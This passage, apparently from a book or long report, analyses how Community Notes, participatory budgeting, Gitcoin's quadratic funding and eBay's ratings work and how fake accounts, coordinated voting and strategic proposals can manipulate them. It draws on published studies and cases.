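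In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta (2025) told its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that it had built the first version of its notes system on X's open-source algorithm. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, and Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a plan to phase out professional fact-checking there if the tests go well. TikTok has a similar system but kept its fact-checkers.

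A note on Meta's platforms carries no formal penalty and doesn't limit who can see the post. The stakes are people's reputations and what the public believes. A politician with a note under a post looks careless or dishonest, and a false claim of election fraud that has no note may convince people that the winner cheated.

### How a note gets published

On X, contributors rate a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). The software then looks for the set of numbers that best predicts all the ratings. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

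r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a general average, i_u is the rater's leniency, i_n is the note's helpfulness, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which can be positive or negative. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

The software estimates every term from the ratings alone, with no information about which raters are on the left or the right. It uses matrix factorisation, which approximates a huge table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note. According to *Gaming Consensus*, the viewpoint scale usually corresponds to political orientation.

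The software chooses the values that minimise the total, over all ratings, of

(r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

where r is the actual rating. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give these weights. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so where shared politics can explain a note's support, the software prefers that explanation. Helpfulness gets only what is left over.

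X displays a note if its helpfulness score, i_n, exceeds 0.4. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues recalculated the scores of notes written up to June 2026 and found none below 0.4 with "helpful" status, so the threshold still holds. The note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose the general average is 0.2, every rater has zero leniency, and 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them lean left, with a viewpoint of −0.5, and 20 lean right, with a viewpoint of +0.5.

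| Note | Helpful, left (of 80) | Helpful, right (of 20) | Total helpful | Helpfulness, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 2 | 78 | 0.325 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0.55 |

With the raters' numbers fixed, scoring a note means drawing a straight line on a graph, with viewpoint along the bottom and average rating up the side. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero, minus the general average, is the note's helpfulness. Note A's line falls from 0.95 on the left to 0.10 on the right. Its height at viewpoint zero is 0.525, and subtracting the general average of 0.20 gives a helpfulness of 0.325. Note B's line is flat at 0.75, so its helpfulness is 0.55. The penalties reduce these scores to about 0.30 and 0.45, so B still passes and A still fails, even though more people found A helpful.

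Polis multiplies support across separate opinion groups, so redrawing those groups can change its results. Community Notes has no groups to redraw, but it reduces all disagreement to a single scale.

### What displayed notes achieve

Most of the evidence on the notes that X displays is favourable. In a study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, medical professionals judged 97% of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. That is impressive on such a contested subject, but it doesn't show that contributors could do without professional fact-checkers, whom they often rely on for sources.

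Displayed notes also appear to reduce resharing moderately, and they prompt some authors to delete false posts. In a survey by Twitter itself, readers who saw a helpful note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post.

*The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its note on X, while most people see a post within the first few hours. Only about 10% of notes ever reach the public, and that share has been falling since May 2024. Many of the rest don't deserve to be shown, but the 97% figure doesn't account for accurate notes that the system left out.

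### Faking agreement to publish a bad note

Since bridging ignores one-sided support, an attacker has to imitate both sides. *Gaming Consensus*, which X staff wrote with researchers at Stanford, describes how. Each fake account first rates existing notes as someone with a chosen viewpoint would, until the software assigns it that viewpoint. Then all the accounts rate the target note "helpful", and the software counts this as support from people who usually disagree.

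X publishes ratings 48 hours late, so an attacker can't look up where a new note falls on the viewpoint scale. The researchers trained a simple model to predict the note's position from its text. They then simulated 100 false accounts on real X data, each rating 100 notes, and the accounts' viewpoints ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

Next they calculated how many extra ratings it would take to raise each recent note above the threshold. Among notes with scores below the median, 7.0% needed fewer than ten ratings from accounts in that range, and 10.7% did if the accounts could have any viewpoint from −1 to 1. Among all notes below the threshold, the shares were 27.2% and 31.6%, respectively. None of the notes with the very lowest scores, under −0.05, could be raised above the threshold with fewer than ten ratings.

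These notes have low scores but are not necessarily false, because an accurate note that one side dislikes also scores low. The same trick could raise its score, but the attacker chooses which notes to promote. Ten ratings from ten accounts cost $30.50, at $3 a month for each account's phone plan and five cents of labour per rating.

The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Suppose all the raters are at −0.5 and like the note. If someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the line through the points tilts up to the right, and its height at zero increases.

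X responded with a new check that recalculates each note's score using only the ratings X requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note stays hidden. An attacker can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000.

A political campaign could easily afford that. But reusing the accounts would be risky, because X also looks for groups that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way. The simulation covered only the core formula. It left out this and other safeguards, as well as the honest raters who arrive after a note is displayed, so 10.7% probably overstates how often such an attack would succeed on X. However, the hundredfold increase comes from a cost formula rather than a trial against real attackers. When de la Fuente and colleagues searched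 a year of X's data for foreign influence operations, they found no strong evidence of effective manipulation.

### Voting a good note off

The documented campaigns have mostly tried to hide notes. Indicator, a news site that covers digital deception, reported that five accounts worked together during the 2024 British election to protect 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets "not helpful". They also posted notes arguing that the tweets needed no correction, sometimes in identical words.

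An unusually high share of the notes that the five accounts targeted later disappeared. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. It found that some of their objections were right and some of their attempts failed. Notes on prominent politicians' posts would also have attracted ordinary Conservative voters, so the five accounts may not have caused all of the disappearances. Indicator thinks this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

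Other attempts take place in the open. An influencer asked their more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note on a post claiming that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event". Within an hour, "not helpful" ratings surged and the note disappeared, de la Fuente and colleagues report. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a similar appeal on a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, after which a note lost its status in about a day. These followers are real people with real accounts, so identity checks would not stop them.

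Truong and colleagues tested how many hostile raters Community Notes can withstand. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. Their "bad raters" judged poor notes honestly but marked down good ones. X's software discards raters who often disagree with its final verdicts, and this worked well when bad raters were few. But when about 12% of raters behaved badly all the time, they began to determine the verdicts. The filter then failed, and the software showed only unhelpful notes.

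On X, 12% of the people active in a month would be more than 70,000 accounts. Nobody is likely to control that many, although the bad raters in this simulation did not need to coordinate. Targeted suppression is a more realistic danger. In other simulations, a minority of 5–20% could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

Truong and colleagues also found that the formula can miss many helpful notes even when every rater is honest. It missed only 1.3% of them when everyone rated every note, but more than 40% when people rated as few notes as they do on X. The figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about raters, but it suggests that many good notes fail because too few of the right people see them.

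Chuai and colleagues studied what happened to real notes after X displayed them. Their data cover 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings up to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of the notes, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on political or health posts, or on posts by influential users.

When a note appeared, the number of ratings it received rose sharply. People who usually agreed with its writer gave it more support, while people who usually disagreed gave it more negative ratings. The researchers' estimates suggest that the negative ratings caused many of the disappearances. The estimates cannot separate organised campaigns from ordinary annoyance, and some of the notes may have deserved to disappear. The same rush of new raters also helps defend against a bad note that false accounts have pushed over the threshold.

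### Sixty notes and no correction

Good notes can fail even when nobody cheats. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed updated some candidates' totals a minute before the others'. Posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, but he received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals.

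DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. X displayed none of the notes, although 51 of them debunked the claim, many with links to official results. The Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles also called the claim false.

NoteTracker, a university dashboard, classified nearly all of the notes as ones on which raters disagreed, rather than ones with too few ratings. DiResta concludes that a group determined to believe a claim can block its correction.

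In the worked example, 95% of left-leaning raters find a note helpful. If we ignore the penalties, more than 25% of right-leaning raters must agree for the note's helpfulness to exceed 0.4, and more than 45% must agree to keep its viewpoint within 0.5 of zero. The right can therefore veto the note if 55% of its raters reject it, although they are only a fifth of all raters. Adding ten thousand raters who split the same way would not change the result.

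Deadlock and manipulation need different remedies. Phone checks, random sampling and the detection of coordinated accounts all make agreement harder to fake, but they can't create agreement among raters who disagree. Lowering the threshold would let some deadlocked notes through but also make agreement easier to fake, and raising it would do the opposite.

The Los Angeles case was not unique. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes in their data on the 2024 US elections. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and up to X's standards, but X had displayed only two of those. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue that the algorithm itself causes such gaps.

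Before the November 2026 midterms, the watchdog NewsGuard collected X posts making false claims about the elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% had no note and 13 did, which implies a sample of about 188 posts. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage may not apply to all false claims. It also doesn't separate posts that lacked a note because raters deadlocked from those for which nobody had written or rated one.

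Meta's version published more political notes than that result might suggest. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes published in the month before the midterms and classified 1,669 as political. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta used to exempt from fact-checking, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context. Meta doesn't release rejected notes or ratings, so outsiders can't look for organised voting or measure how often raters deadlock. The Oversight Board has said that notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking.

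The requirement that blocks these notes may also be why people trust the ones that appear. De la Fuente and colleagues found support for Community Notes across the political spectrum, even among users whose own posts had received notes. They suggest that confidence might fall if X showed more notes on divisive topics. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, people trust Community Notes partly because it shows so few notes on the disputes where corrections matter most.

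### AI note writers

In 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes, which human contributors still rate. Purnell compared AI and human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total, and their share reached 12.7% by March. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The AI notes also took less rating effort, with 304 ratings per displayed note compared with 908 for human notes.

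The comparison doesn't prove that AI writes better notes about the same posts, because the AI accounts may have chosen easier ones. Purnell also found that, among notes that received a final verdict, the success rate was 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans. But that calculation leaves out notes that X's software had held back because their support was too one-sided, and so excludes many of the disputes in which good notes are most likely to fail.

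AI programs wrote 13 of the notes on the Los Angeles rumour, and like the rest, these were never shown to the public. X's own AI tool at first made the error worse by confirming that the screenshot was genuine and producing a note that supported the claim. It later corrected the note. The requirement that blocked the good notes also kept the faulty version from the public.

DiResta then built her own AI note writer for the midterms, which she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). Many state and local government websites block automated programs, so her bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already published. On fiercely partisan subjects, even accurate and neutrally worded notes often failed to appear.

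She also found that X itself runs the six AI writers that produce most of the AI notes. Human raters still decide which notes the public sees, and outsiders can check the scores using X's published data. But part of the system's appeal was that corrections came from ordinary users, not the company. If X's programs write a growing share of the notes, people who distrust X will have a new reason to doubt them, even if they are accurate.

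## Participatory budgeting when real money is at stake

Prediction markets, Polis and Community Notes all started at low stakes and moved to higher ones, while participatory budgeting partly did the reverse. It began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of about 1.3 million people, with decisions about which poor neighbourhoods would get sewers and paved streets. By 2013, 2,700 governments had adopted some version of it (Abers, Brandão and colleagues, 2018, *Porto Alegre*). Many of these versions control very little money.

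Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has one of the longer-running American programmes, halved its participatory budget to $500,000, or about $4 per resident (Metcalf, 2026, *Cambridge halves participatory budgeting to $500,000 as 13th annual cycle kicks off*). Albuquerque offered $1.7 million to a single council district and let anyone aged 11 or over vote (Frederick, 2026, *Albuquerque District 6 voters can weigh in on how to spend $1.7M*). Paris spent €82 million on projects in 2022, or nearly €40 per resident, according to Democracy Technologies.

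Copies of Porto Alegre's participatory budgeting also differ in how binding they are. Since 2018, Polish law has required larger cities to put at least 0.5% of their spending to a residents' vote, and councils may not remove the winning projects or change them substantially. The original process in Porto Alegre had no such legal protection.

### Assemblies, delegates and criteria

Each year Porto Alegre held open assemblies in 16 regions of the city. Residents proposed public works such as paving, water mains and clinics, and elected delegates in proportion to attendance. The delegates met for several months and ranked the region's proposals, with a separate list for each kind of work. Each region also elected two members of a citywide budget council, which divided the money among departments and regions and then chose projects in the order the regions had ranked them. The city published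 the result as an Investment Plan that named every project and its expected cost.

The council divided the money among regions by scoring each one on its population, how badly it lacked the service being funded, and how high its residents had ranked that service. A region with few paved streets therefore had an advantage in getting money for paving.

The rules rewarded groups that could bring many people to meetings. By 2002 about 17,000 residents, little more than 1% of the population, were taking part, according to SDG16+. If they were spread evenly, each region had about 1,000 participants, so a neighbourhood association that brought another 100 would have gained about 9% of its region's delegates. The number of neighbourhood associations doubled from 300 in 1988 to 600 in 2000, which Abers and colleagues attribute to the incentive to organise.

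People had to attend the assemblies in person, which protected against Sybil attacks, where one person poses as many. Packing a meeting also had limited effect, because allocations depended partly on a region's population and its shortage of sewers, which attendance did not change.

### What the money bought

The share of households connected to sewers rose from 46% in 1989 to 85% in 2002. Between 1989 and 1996 the city built 900 km of sewers and storm drains, compared with 1,100 km under all previous governments. City spending per person between 1992 and 2000 clearly favoured the poorest regions. In 1998, 30% of the people in the assemblies earned less than twice the minimum wage, compared with 11% of the city's population, although the very poorest came less often.

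Participatory budgeting did not cause all of this. Brazil's 1988 constitution had given cities more money, and the Workers' Party, which governed Porto Alegre from 1989 to 2004, wanted to spend it on poor areas anyway.

Two studies compared many Brazilian cities to separate the effect of the process from such trends. Sónia Gonçalves used data from 1990 to 2004 and found that cities with participatory budgeting spent a larger share of their budgets on health and sanitation, and that infant mortality fell in those cities. Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler also found more health spending and lower infant mortality, and the association was stronger where the process had lasted more than eight years.

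Participatory budgeting could plausibly reduce infant deaths by funding clean water and sewers, which prevent fatal infections. But cities chose whether to adopt it, and a mayor who cares about poor neighbourhoods may both adopt participatory budgeting and build clinics. Following the same cities over time only partly separates the effects of the two. The programmes that lasted were also the ones that politicians had reasons to keep.

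### How Porto Alegre's process lost its money

The Investment Plan was a promise by the mayor and had no legal force. According to city records, the government still completed 82% of the 5,556 projects in the plans for 1994–2004 by the end of that period. It completed only 42% of the 3,712 projects in the plans for 2005–16.

The Workers' Party lost the mayor's office in the 2004 election. The winner, José Fogaça, had promised to keep participatory budgeting, which was more popular than the party that had created it. He kept the assemblies but moved management of the process out of the mayor's office and put more effort into partnerships with charities and businesses. The value of completed projects fell from R$524 million in 2001–04 to R$18 million in 2013–16.

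His successor, José Fortunati, gave the process more legal weight through a new law that required the elected city council to approve the itemised list of projects. Officials expected this to make departments carry out the projects, but they were not completed any faster. Abers and colleagues suggest that the law may even have done harm, because members of the budget council now needed the goodwill of politicians who traded favours for votes. A separate change removed the budget council's term limits, so the same people could stay for years. One scholar told Abers and colleagues that "community oligarchies" had captured the process.

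The largest sums did not go through the assemblies. In 2013 the city's budget included a federal loan of R$403 million for World Cup works, while the projects in the Investment Plan came to R$174 million. The mayor said the budget forums had discussed the World Cup projects, but residents had not proposed them.

In March 2017 Porto Alegre's new mayor announced a two-year suspension of participatory budgeting, which later resumed on a much smaller scale. The city government reserved R$20 million for residents' demands in its 2025 budget, twice as much as when it created the reserve. That was about 0.16% of the total budget, which was R$12.4 billion according to the city council (Câmara Municipal). The process had controlled around 15% of the budget in 1991–94 and 8% or 9% in most years from 1995 to 2000. The comparison is rough because departments may pay for some demands from other funds,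 but the difference is very large.

Political support probably mattered more than the formal rules, since the city carried out most projects when the law didn't require it to, and fewer after the council began voting on them. Money also mattered, since changes in federal law had cut the city's revenue after 1995 and unbuilt projects were piling up before the Workers' Party left office. The records can't show how many projects a more committed mayor would have built with the same revenue.

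Attendance stayed fairly stable through 2016, so it was of little use as a warning sign. Some activists in the Partenon district kept going to meetings they considered useless, partly to make it harder for the city to close the process for good.

### Greedy counting and equal shares

Most cities now let residents vote directly on a list of projects, often online. Cities usually choose the winners by the greedy rule, which goes through the projects from most votes to fewest and funds each one that still fits in the budget.

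Even this simple rule needs a decision about leftover money. Gelauff and Goel, who help run a voting platform that has hosted more than 150 ballots, give an example in *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) with a budget of $100. Project A costs $70, B costs $50 and C costs $30, and they finish in that order. After paying for A, the organiser can give B the remaining $30, skip B and fund C in full, or save the money for next year. Unless the organiser has announced the choice in advance, the backers of B and C both have grounds for complaint.

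The greedy rule can also let a majority spend the entire budget. Computer scientists designed the Method of Equal Shares to prevent this. It divides the budget equally among the voters and lets them buy projects together. If a town has $100,000 and 1,000 voters, of whom 600 live by the river and 400 on the hill, each voter gets $100, so the hill residents have $40,000 between them.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
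|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside path | $60,000 | all 600 by the river | Funded | Funded |
| Riverside playground | $40,000 | 500 of the same 600 | Funded | Not funded |
| Hilltop library | $40,000 | all 400 on the hill | Not funded | Funded |

The greedy rule funds the path and the playground, which uses up the budget and leaves the hill residents with nothing. Under Equal Shares, each voter starts with $100. The path's 600 supporters spend all their money on it, so they have none left for the playground. The 400 hill residents still have $40,000 between them, which pays for the library.

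In general, Equal Shares looks for the fraction ρ of a project's cost that each supporter would have to pay. Supporters who have less than that pay whatever they have left, and the others make up the difference:

sum over supporters of min(money left, ρ × cost) = cost

The rule funds the project with the lowest ρ, takes the money from its supporters and repeats the calculation. Here ρ is 1/600 for the path, 1/500 for the playground and 1/400 for the library, so the rule funds the path first. The process ends when no remaining project has supporters who can afford it. That often leaves some money unspent, and the city needs a second rule to allocate it.

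Neither result is simply correct, since someone who believes in majority rule could reasonably prefer the playground, which has 100 more supporters than the library. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) showed 180 Zurich students the results of both rules in a fictional vote. After an explanation, the students rated Equal Shares as fairer. They had nothing at stake, however, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether real losers would accept the method. Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland began using Equal Shares in 2023.

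### Asking for more money

People who propose projects, as well as voters, can behave strategically, because they choose the cost of their proposals. A cycling group, for example, can ask for fresh paint on a few lanes or for a whole new network.

In *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting*, Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2024) model proposers' choice of project costs as a game. Each proposer wants as much money as possible, provided the project still wins. The researchers assume that proposers know exactly how people will vote and that voters do not care about cost. They then look for equilibria, in which no proposer can gain by changing a project's cost while the others keep theirs the same.

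The paper proves that under the greedy rule, the most popular project's backers ask for the entire budget in every equilibrium. The path in the example would still win at $100,000, because its 600 votes count before anything else. Under Equal Shares, a project can't cost more than its supporters' combined share. The path's supporters have $60,000, so if its backers asked for $61,000, they would get nothing.

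Equal Shares does not remove the incentive to ask for more money. A proposer with loyal supporters can still claim all of the money allotted to them, including what they would have spent on other projects. In the paper's model, the version of Equal Shares that cities use leads to fewer and more expensive projects than some of the less common rules. The paper presents this as partly an advantage, because a city may struggle to manage dozens of tiny projects.

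They then simulated the proposers, using real ballots from a district of Warsaw and a neighbourhood of Amsterdam. In each of 10,000 rounds, one randomly chosen proposer raised the cost of a winning project or cut the cost of a losing one by up to a tenth. Under the greedy rule, the most popular project ended up with the whole budget in both places.

Amsterdam used the greedy rule in those two elections, and the most popular projects could have cost far more and still won. Contrary to the model's prediction, the real proposers left a great deal of money unclaimed. They did not know the votes in advance, and city staff usually check the costs. Many probably wanted a particular bench or bike path and had no use for more money.

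One of the model's assumptions has some support from real votes. Gelauff and Goel compared ballots that let people choose a fixed number of projects with ballots that required their choices to fit within the budget. In most elections, people chose more expensive projects on the fixed-number ballots, which suggests that they pay less attention to cost when the ballot does not force them to.

Bundling is the clearest sign of strategic behavior in city data. Under the greedy rule, three small repairs in different areas may each get too few votes to win, while a single project that covers all three can win. Faliszewski and colleagues note that some cities' ballots include such projects. But repairs may also be bundled for non-strategic reasons, such as a contractor charging less to do them together.

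### Leaving a popular project off the ballot

A group with several ideas can gain by withholding its most popular one. *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a €75,000 budget, the greedy rule and two groups, one that wants parks and one that wants cycle paths.

| Project | Cost | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Park 1 | €50,000 | 6,000 |
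| Park 2 | €30,000 | 5,000 |
| Cycling 1 | €10,000 | 4,000 |
| Park 3 | €30,000 | 3,000 |
| Cycling 2 | €7,000 | 2,000 |
| Cycling 3 | €7,000 | 1,000 |

If both groups submit everything, Park 1 wins and leaves €25,000, which is too little for either of the other parks. All three cycling projects fit, so the parks group gets €50,000 and the cycling group €24,000. If the parks group holds back Park 1, its other two parks win and it gets €60,000. The cycling group then gets only Cycling 1, worth €10,000. It can respond by holding back Cycling 1, which leaves enough money for its two cheaper projects, worth €14,000 together. Neither group can then do better by changing its submissions.

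The parks group gains €10,000, but the 6,000 people who wanted Park 1 cannot vote for it, and a full recount of the ballots would find nothing wrong.

To test how often holding back projects would benefit a group, the paper took 187 real elections with up to 10 projects each and randomly divided the projects among two to five imaginary groups. With two groups and the greedy rule, submitting everything was an equilibrium in 133 of the 187 elections; with five groups, it was in 130 of 140. The difference is probably because a group with only one or two projects has little to hold back.

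Where groups gained by withholding projects under the greedy rule, the number of voters who got at least one project they had voted for was 16–18% lower on average than if every group had submitted everything. Groups needed little information about the votes to choose which projects to withhold. Strategies based on a random 1% of the ballots almost always served them at least as well as submitting everything.

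The study used real ballots but invented the groups, assigning each a random selection of projects. A real parks association would own similar projects with overlapping supporters, and might care more about one park than about its total spending. The study includes no observed case of a proposer withholding a project. City records would rarely show this, because they don't list ideas that people chose not to submit.

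### Who votes, and what happens afterwards

Direct voting doesn't require people to attend an assembly, so organisers need another way to establish who is voting. The platform that Gelauff and Goel describe lets organisers require a code sent by text message, personal details or a code issued in advance, or skip verification. They can also cancel votes afterwards, for example if a voter turns out to live elsewhere.

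Personal details are a weak check on a voter's identity when other people know them. A school, employer or sports club may hold the names, addresses and identity numbers of hundreds of people. It could vote in the names of those who did not plan to vote, and most of them would not find out. A city could catch this by sending each voter a confirmation, but only if it already has a phone number or address that the attacker did not supply.

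Open mobilisation is harder to judge. When children can vote from the age of 11, as in Albuquerque, a school that wants a new playground has hundreds of potential voters in one building. Teachers who explain the options are providing political education, but telling children what to choose while watching them vote is closer to coercion. Both produce the same ballots, and published data sets don't help distinguish them because researchers remove names and exact times to protect voters' privacy. The data also don't show whether anyone paid for a vote.

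Belo Horizonte, another Brazilian city, shows how identity checks and broken promises can both affect participation. It held online budget votes in 2006, 2008 and 2011, and residents used their voter registration numbers to identify themselves. About 173,000 people took part in the first vote and 124,000 in the second, which offered a choice among a few large road projects. Voters chose to rebuild the junction at Praça São Vicente, but the city had not done so by 2011, when participation fell to about 25,000.

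By then the city had also tightened online registration and put less effort into publicity, so the unbuilt junction does not explain the whole drop. But the case illustrates a drawback of larger projects. The 2008 vote offered residents more valuable works than the 2006 vote, but it had only one winner, so when that project stalled, the entire vote had produced nothing.

### Seven million votes in Rio Grande do Sul

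Rio Grande do Sul, the state whose capital is Porto Alegre, runs its own budget vote. In June 2014 residents could vote online or in person, which provided an unusually good test of whether online voting changes the result. *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* compares 1.3 million online votes with 5.7 million cast on paper. Each person could choose several projects and priorities, so these votes came from 255,751 online voters and 1,059,842 offline voters, together about 15% of the voting-age population.

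Exit polls in Porto Alegre found that online voters were more often male, under 30 and university-educated. More than two-thirds said they would not have voted if they had to do it in person. If these people had wanted different things from other voters, online voting could have shifted money from poor residents to richer ones.

Online voting apparently did not change the results much. Across 440 proposals, the paper share of the vote accounted for 84% of the variation in the online share. Online voters were no less favourable than paper voters to projects that mainly helped the poor, although only 44 of the proposals clearly did so. Online voting could still have changed the winners in a few close contests. Four-fifths of voters used paper, so the online vote would have had to be very different to change many results.

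One possible reason for the similarity is that most people knew little about the proposals, and both groups tended to choose items near the top of the ballot and items with longer descriptions. Among non-voters, 78% had not heard of the vote. Moving a proposal from first place to twentieth lowered its vote share by about 1.5 percentage points, a large drop given that the average proposal got about 6% of the votes. Whoever arranges the ballot therefore has some influence over the result.

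Comparing online and paper votes also provides a rough check for fraud. If someone had cast thousands of false online votes for one hospital, its online share would probably have been noticeably higher than its paper share. Large-scale ballot stuffing across the state would have made the online and paper results less alike. A small attack in one region could still have gone unnoticed, and the check works only while enough people vote in person. The state still holds the vote, and in 2026 residents could take part through a website or WhatsApp, according to Correio do Povo's *Consulta Popular 2026 abre votação na segunda-feira; saiba como participar* (2026).

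### Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, has no city limits and no electoral roll. In 2019 it began using quadratic funding, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl had proposed the year before. People donate to projects they like, and sponsors provide a pool of money to top up the donations. The method gives each project a score:

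score = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's donation. A single gift of $100 scores 100. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and squaring that sum gives the project a score of 10,000. The project is entitled to the difference between its score and its donations, which is nothing in the first case and $9,900 in the second. Since the pool is usually too small to pay every project in full, the platform scales the payments down.

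The formula treats many small gifts as better evidence of a public benefit than one large gift, so it needs an accurate count of donors. Someone who divides a sum T equally among n accounts gets a score of n × T, so using 100 accounts multiplies the score by 100 without increasing the total donated.

Suppose the pool is $10,000 and an honest project has 200 donors who give $1 each, which entitles it to $39,800. A fraudster sets up a second project and donates $1 to it from each of 100 false accounts, which entitles it to $9,900. After scaling, the fraudulent project receives about $1,992 from the pool, and the fraudster also gets the $100 in donations back. Each false account has therefore earned about $20. In the University of Cambridge's data, verifying an account by phone cost less than $5 on average even in Japan, so the attack would still be profitable if a phone check were the only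 safeguard.

Gitcoin's first round offered $25,000, and some later rounds offered more than $1 million. As the pools grew, its fraud team found clusters of accounts that appeared to belong to the same people. In some rounds, the team flagged more than a quarter of all donor accounts. Flagging relies on patterns of behaviour, so the total probably includes some honest donors.

Many of the people behind these accounts may have been hoping for free tokens from new cryptocurrency projects, like some of Polymarket's wash traders, rather than trying to win money from the pool. They donated a dollar from each of several accounts in the hope of qualifying, and in 2022 the Ethereum network Optimism did give tokens to past Gitcoin donors. Their motive had nothing to do with which projects deserved money, but their donations still changed how Gitcoin divided the pool.

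Gitcoin first offered larger matching payments for donors who verified their identity. In 2022 it introduced Passport, which scores donors on evidence such as old social media accounts and checks by identity services. Donors need a high enough score for their gifts to count fully, and a genuine donor with little online history can fall short.

A project's owner can also pay 100 real friends to donate $1 each, and every account will pass the identity checks. Under the formula, each pair of donors adds 2 × √(their two gifts multiplied together) to a project's match. One hundred people who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and at $2 per pair they produce the whole $9,900. Buterin proposed reducing a pair's contribution if the same two people support many of the same projects, so a ring of accounts that always donate together would earn much less.

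In 2024 Gitcoin used a related method that gives more weight to support from donors in different clusters, much as bridging does in Polis and Community Notes. Both methods also penalise honest communities whose members like the same things. An attacker can respond by making their accounts' other donations look unrelated, though this takes more money and effort.

Gitcoin also removed suspicious donations after a round closed and recalculated the payments before sending any money. This gave its staff time to catch attacks that the automatic checks had missed, but it also made a project's final payment depend partly on their judgement of which donors were real.

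## Marketplace ratings that came to decide sales and jobs

Gitcoin's main difficulty was telling real donors from fake ones. Marketplaces that publish customer ratings have the same difficulty with fake reviews, and also have trouble getting real customers to report what they think.

eBay opened in 1995 as a site where strangers auctioned small items to one another. The buyer usually paid first and had to trust the seller to send the item. As Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, recalls, few people foresaw that strangers thousands of miles apart would trade this way. Ratings, which eBay introduced in 1996, helped make it possible. By 2007 its 84 million users were trading $60 billion of goods a year, and most research found that sellers with better ratings sold more or charged more.

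### Why eBay's buyers kept quiet

Until 2007, eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and it published each rating immediately. A seller could therefore wait for the buyer's rating and then give the same one in return.

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already left one, and 51% of the time if not. When both sides were unhappy, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases, typically within a day of the buyer's negative rating. Bad ratings could also hurt buyers, since about 65% of users both bought and sold.

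Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the transactions that both sides rated, but the threat of it kept many buyers from complaining. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21% of transactions, yet two-thirds of rated users had a perfect record.

### How eBay repaired its ratings

Buyers reported good trades partly because sellers tended to rate them well in return. Letting only buyers rate, the simplest fix, would have removed that incentive. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, they did so after about 41% of sales, compared with about 70% on eBay.

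Bolton and colleagues, who were advising eBay, compared two milder changes. One would hide both ratings until each side had rated or the deadline had passed. The other would keep the old ratings and add detailed seller ratings, which only buyers could give and eBay would publish only as averages.

They tested both with 192 students. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the winner's payment went straight to the seller. The seller then chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100%. Lower quality cost the seller less. Since buyers could not cheat, any negative rating from a seller was retaliation.

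| | Old system | Hidden ratings | Detailed seller ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Increase in the total value of trade | – | 16% (could be chance) | 27% |

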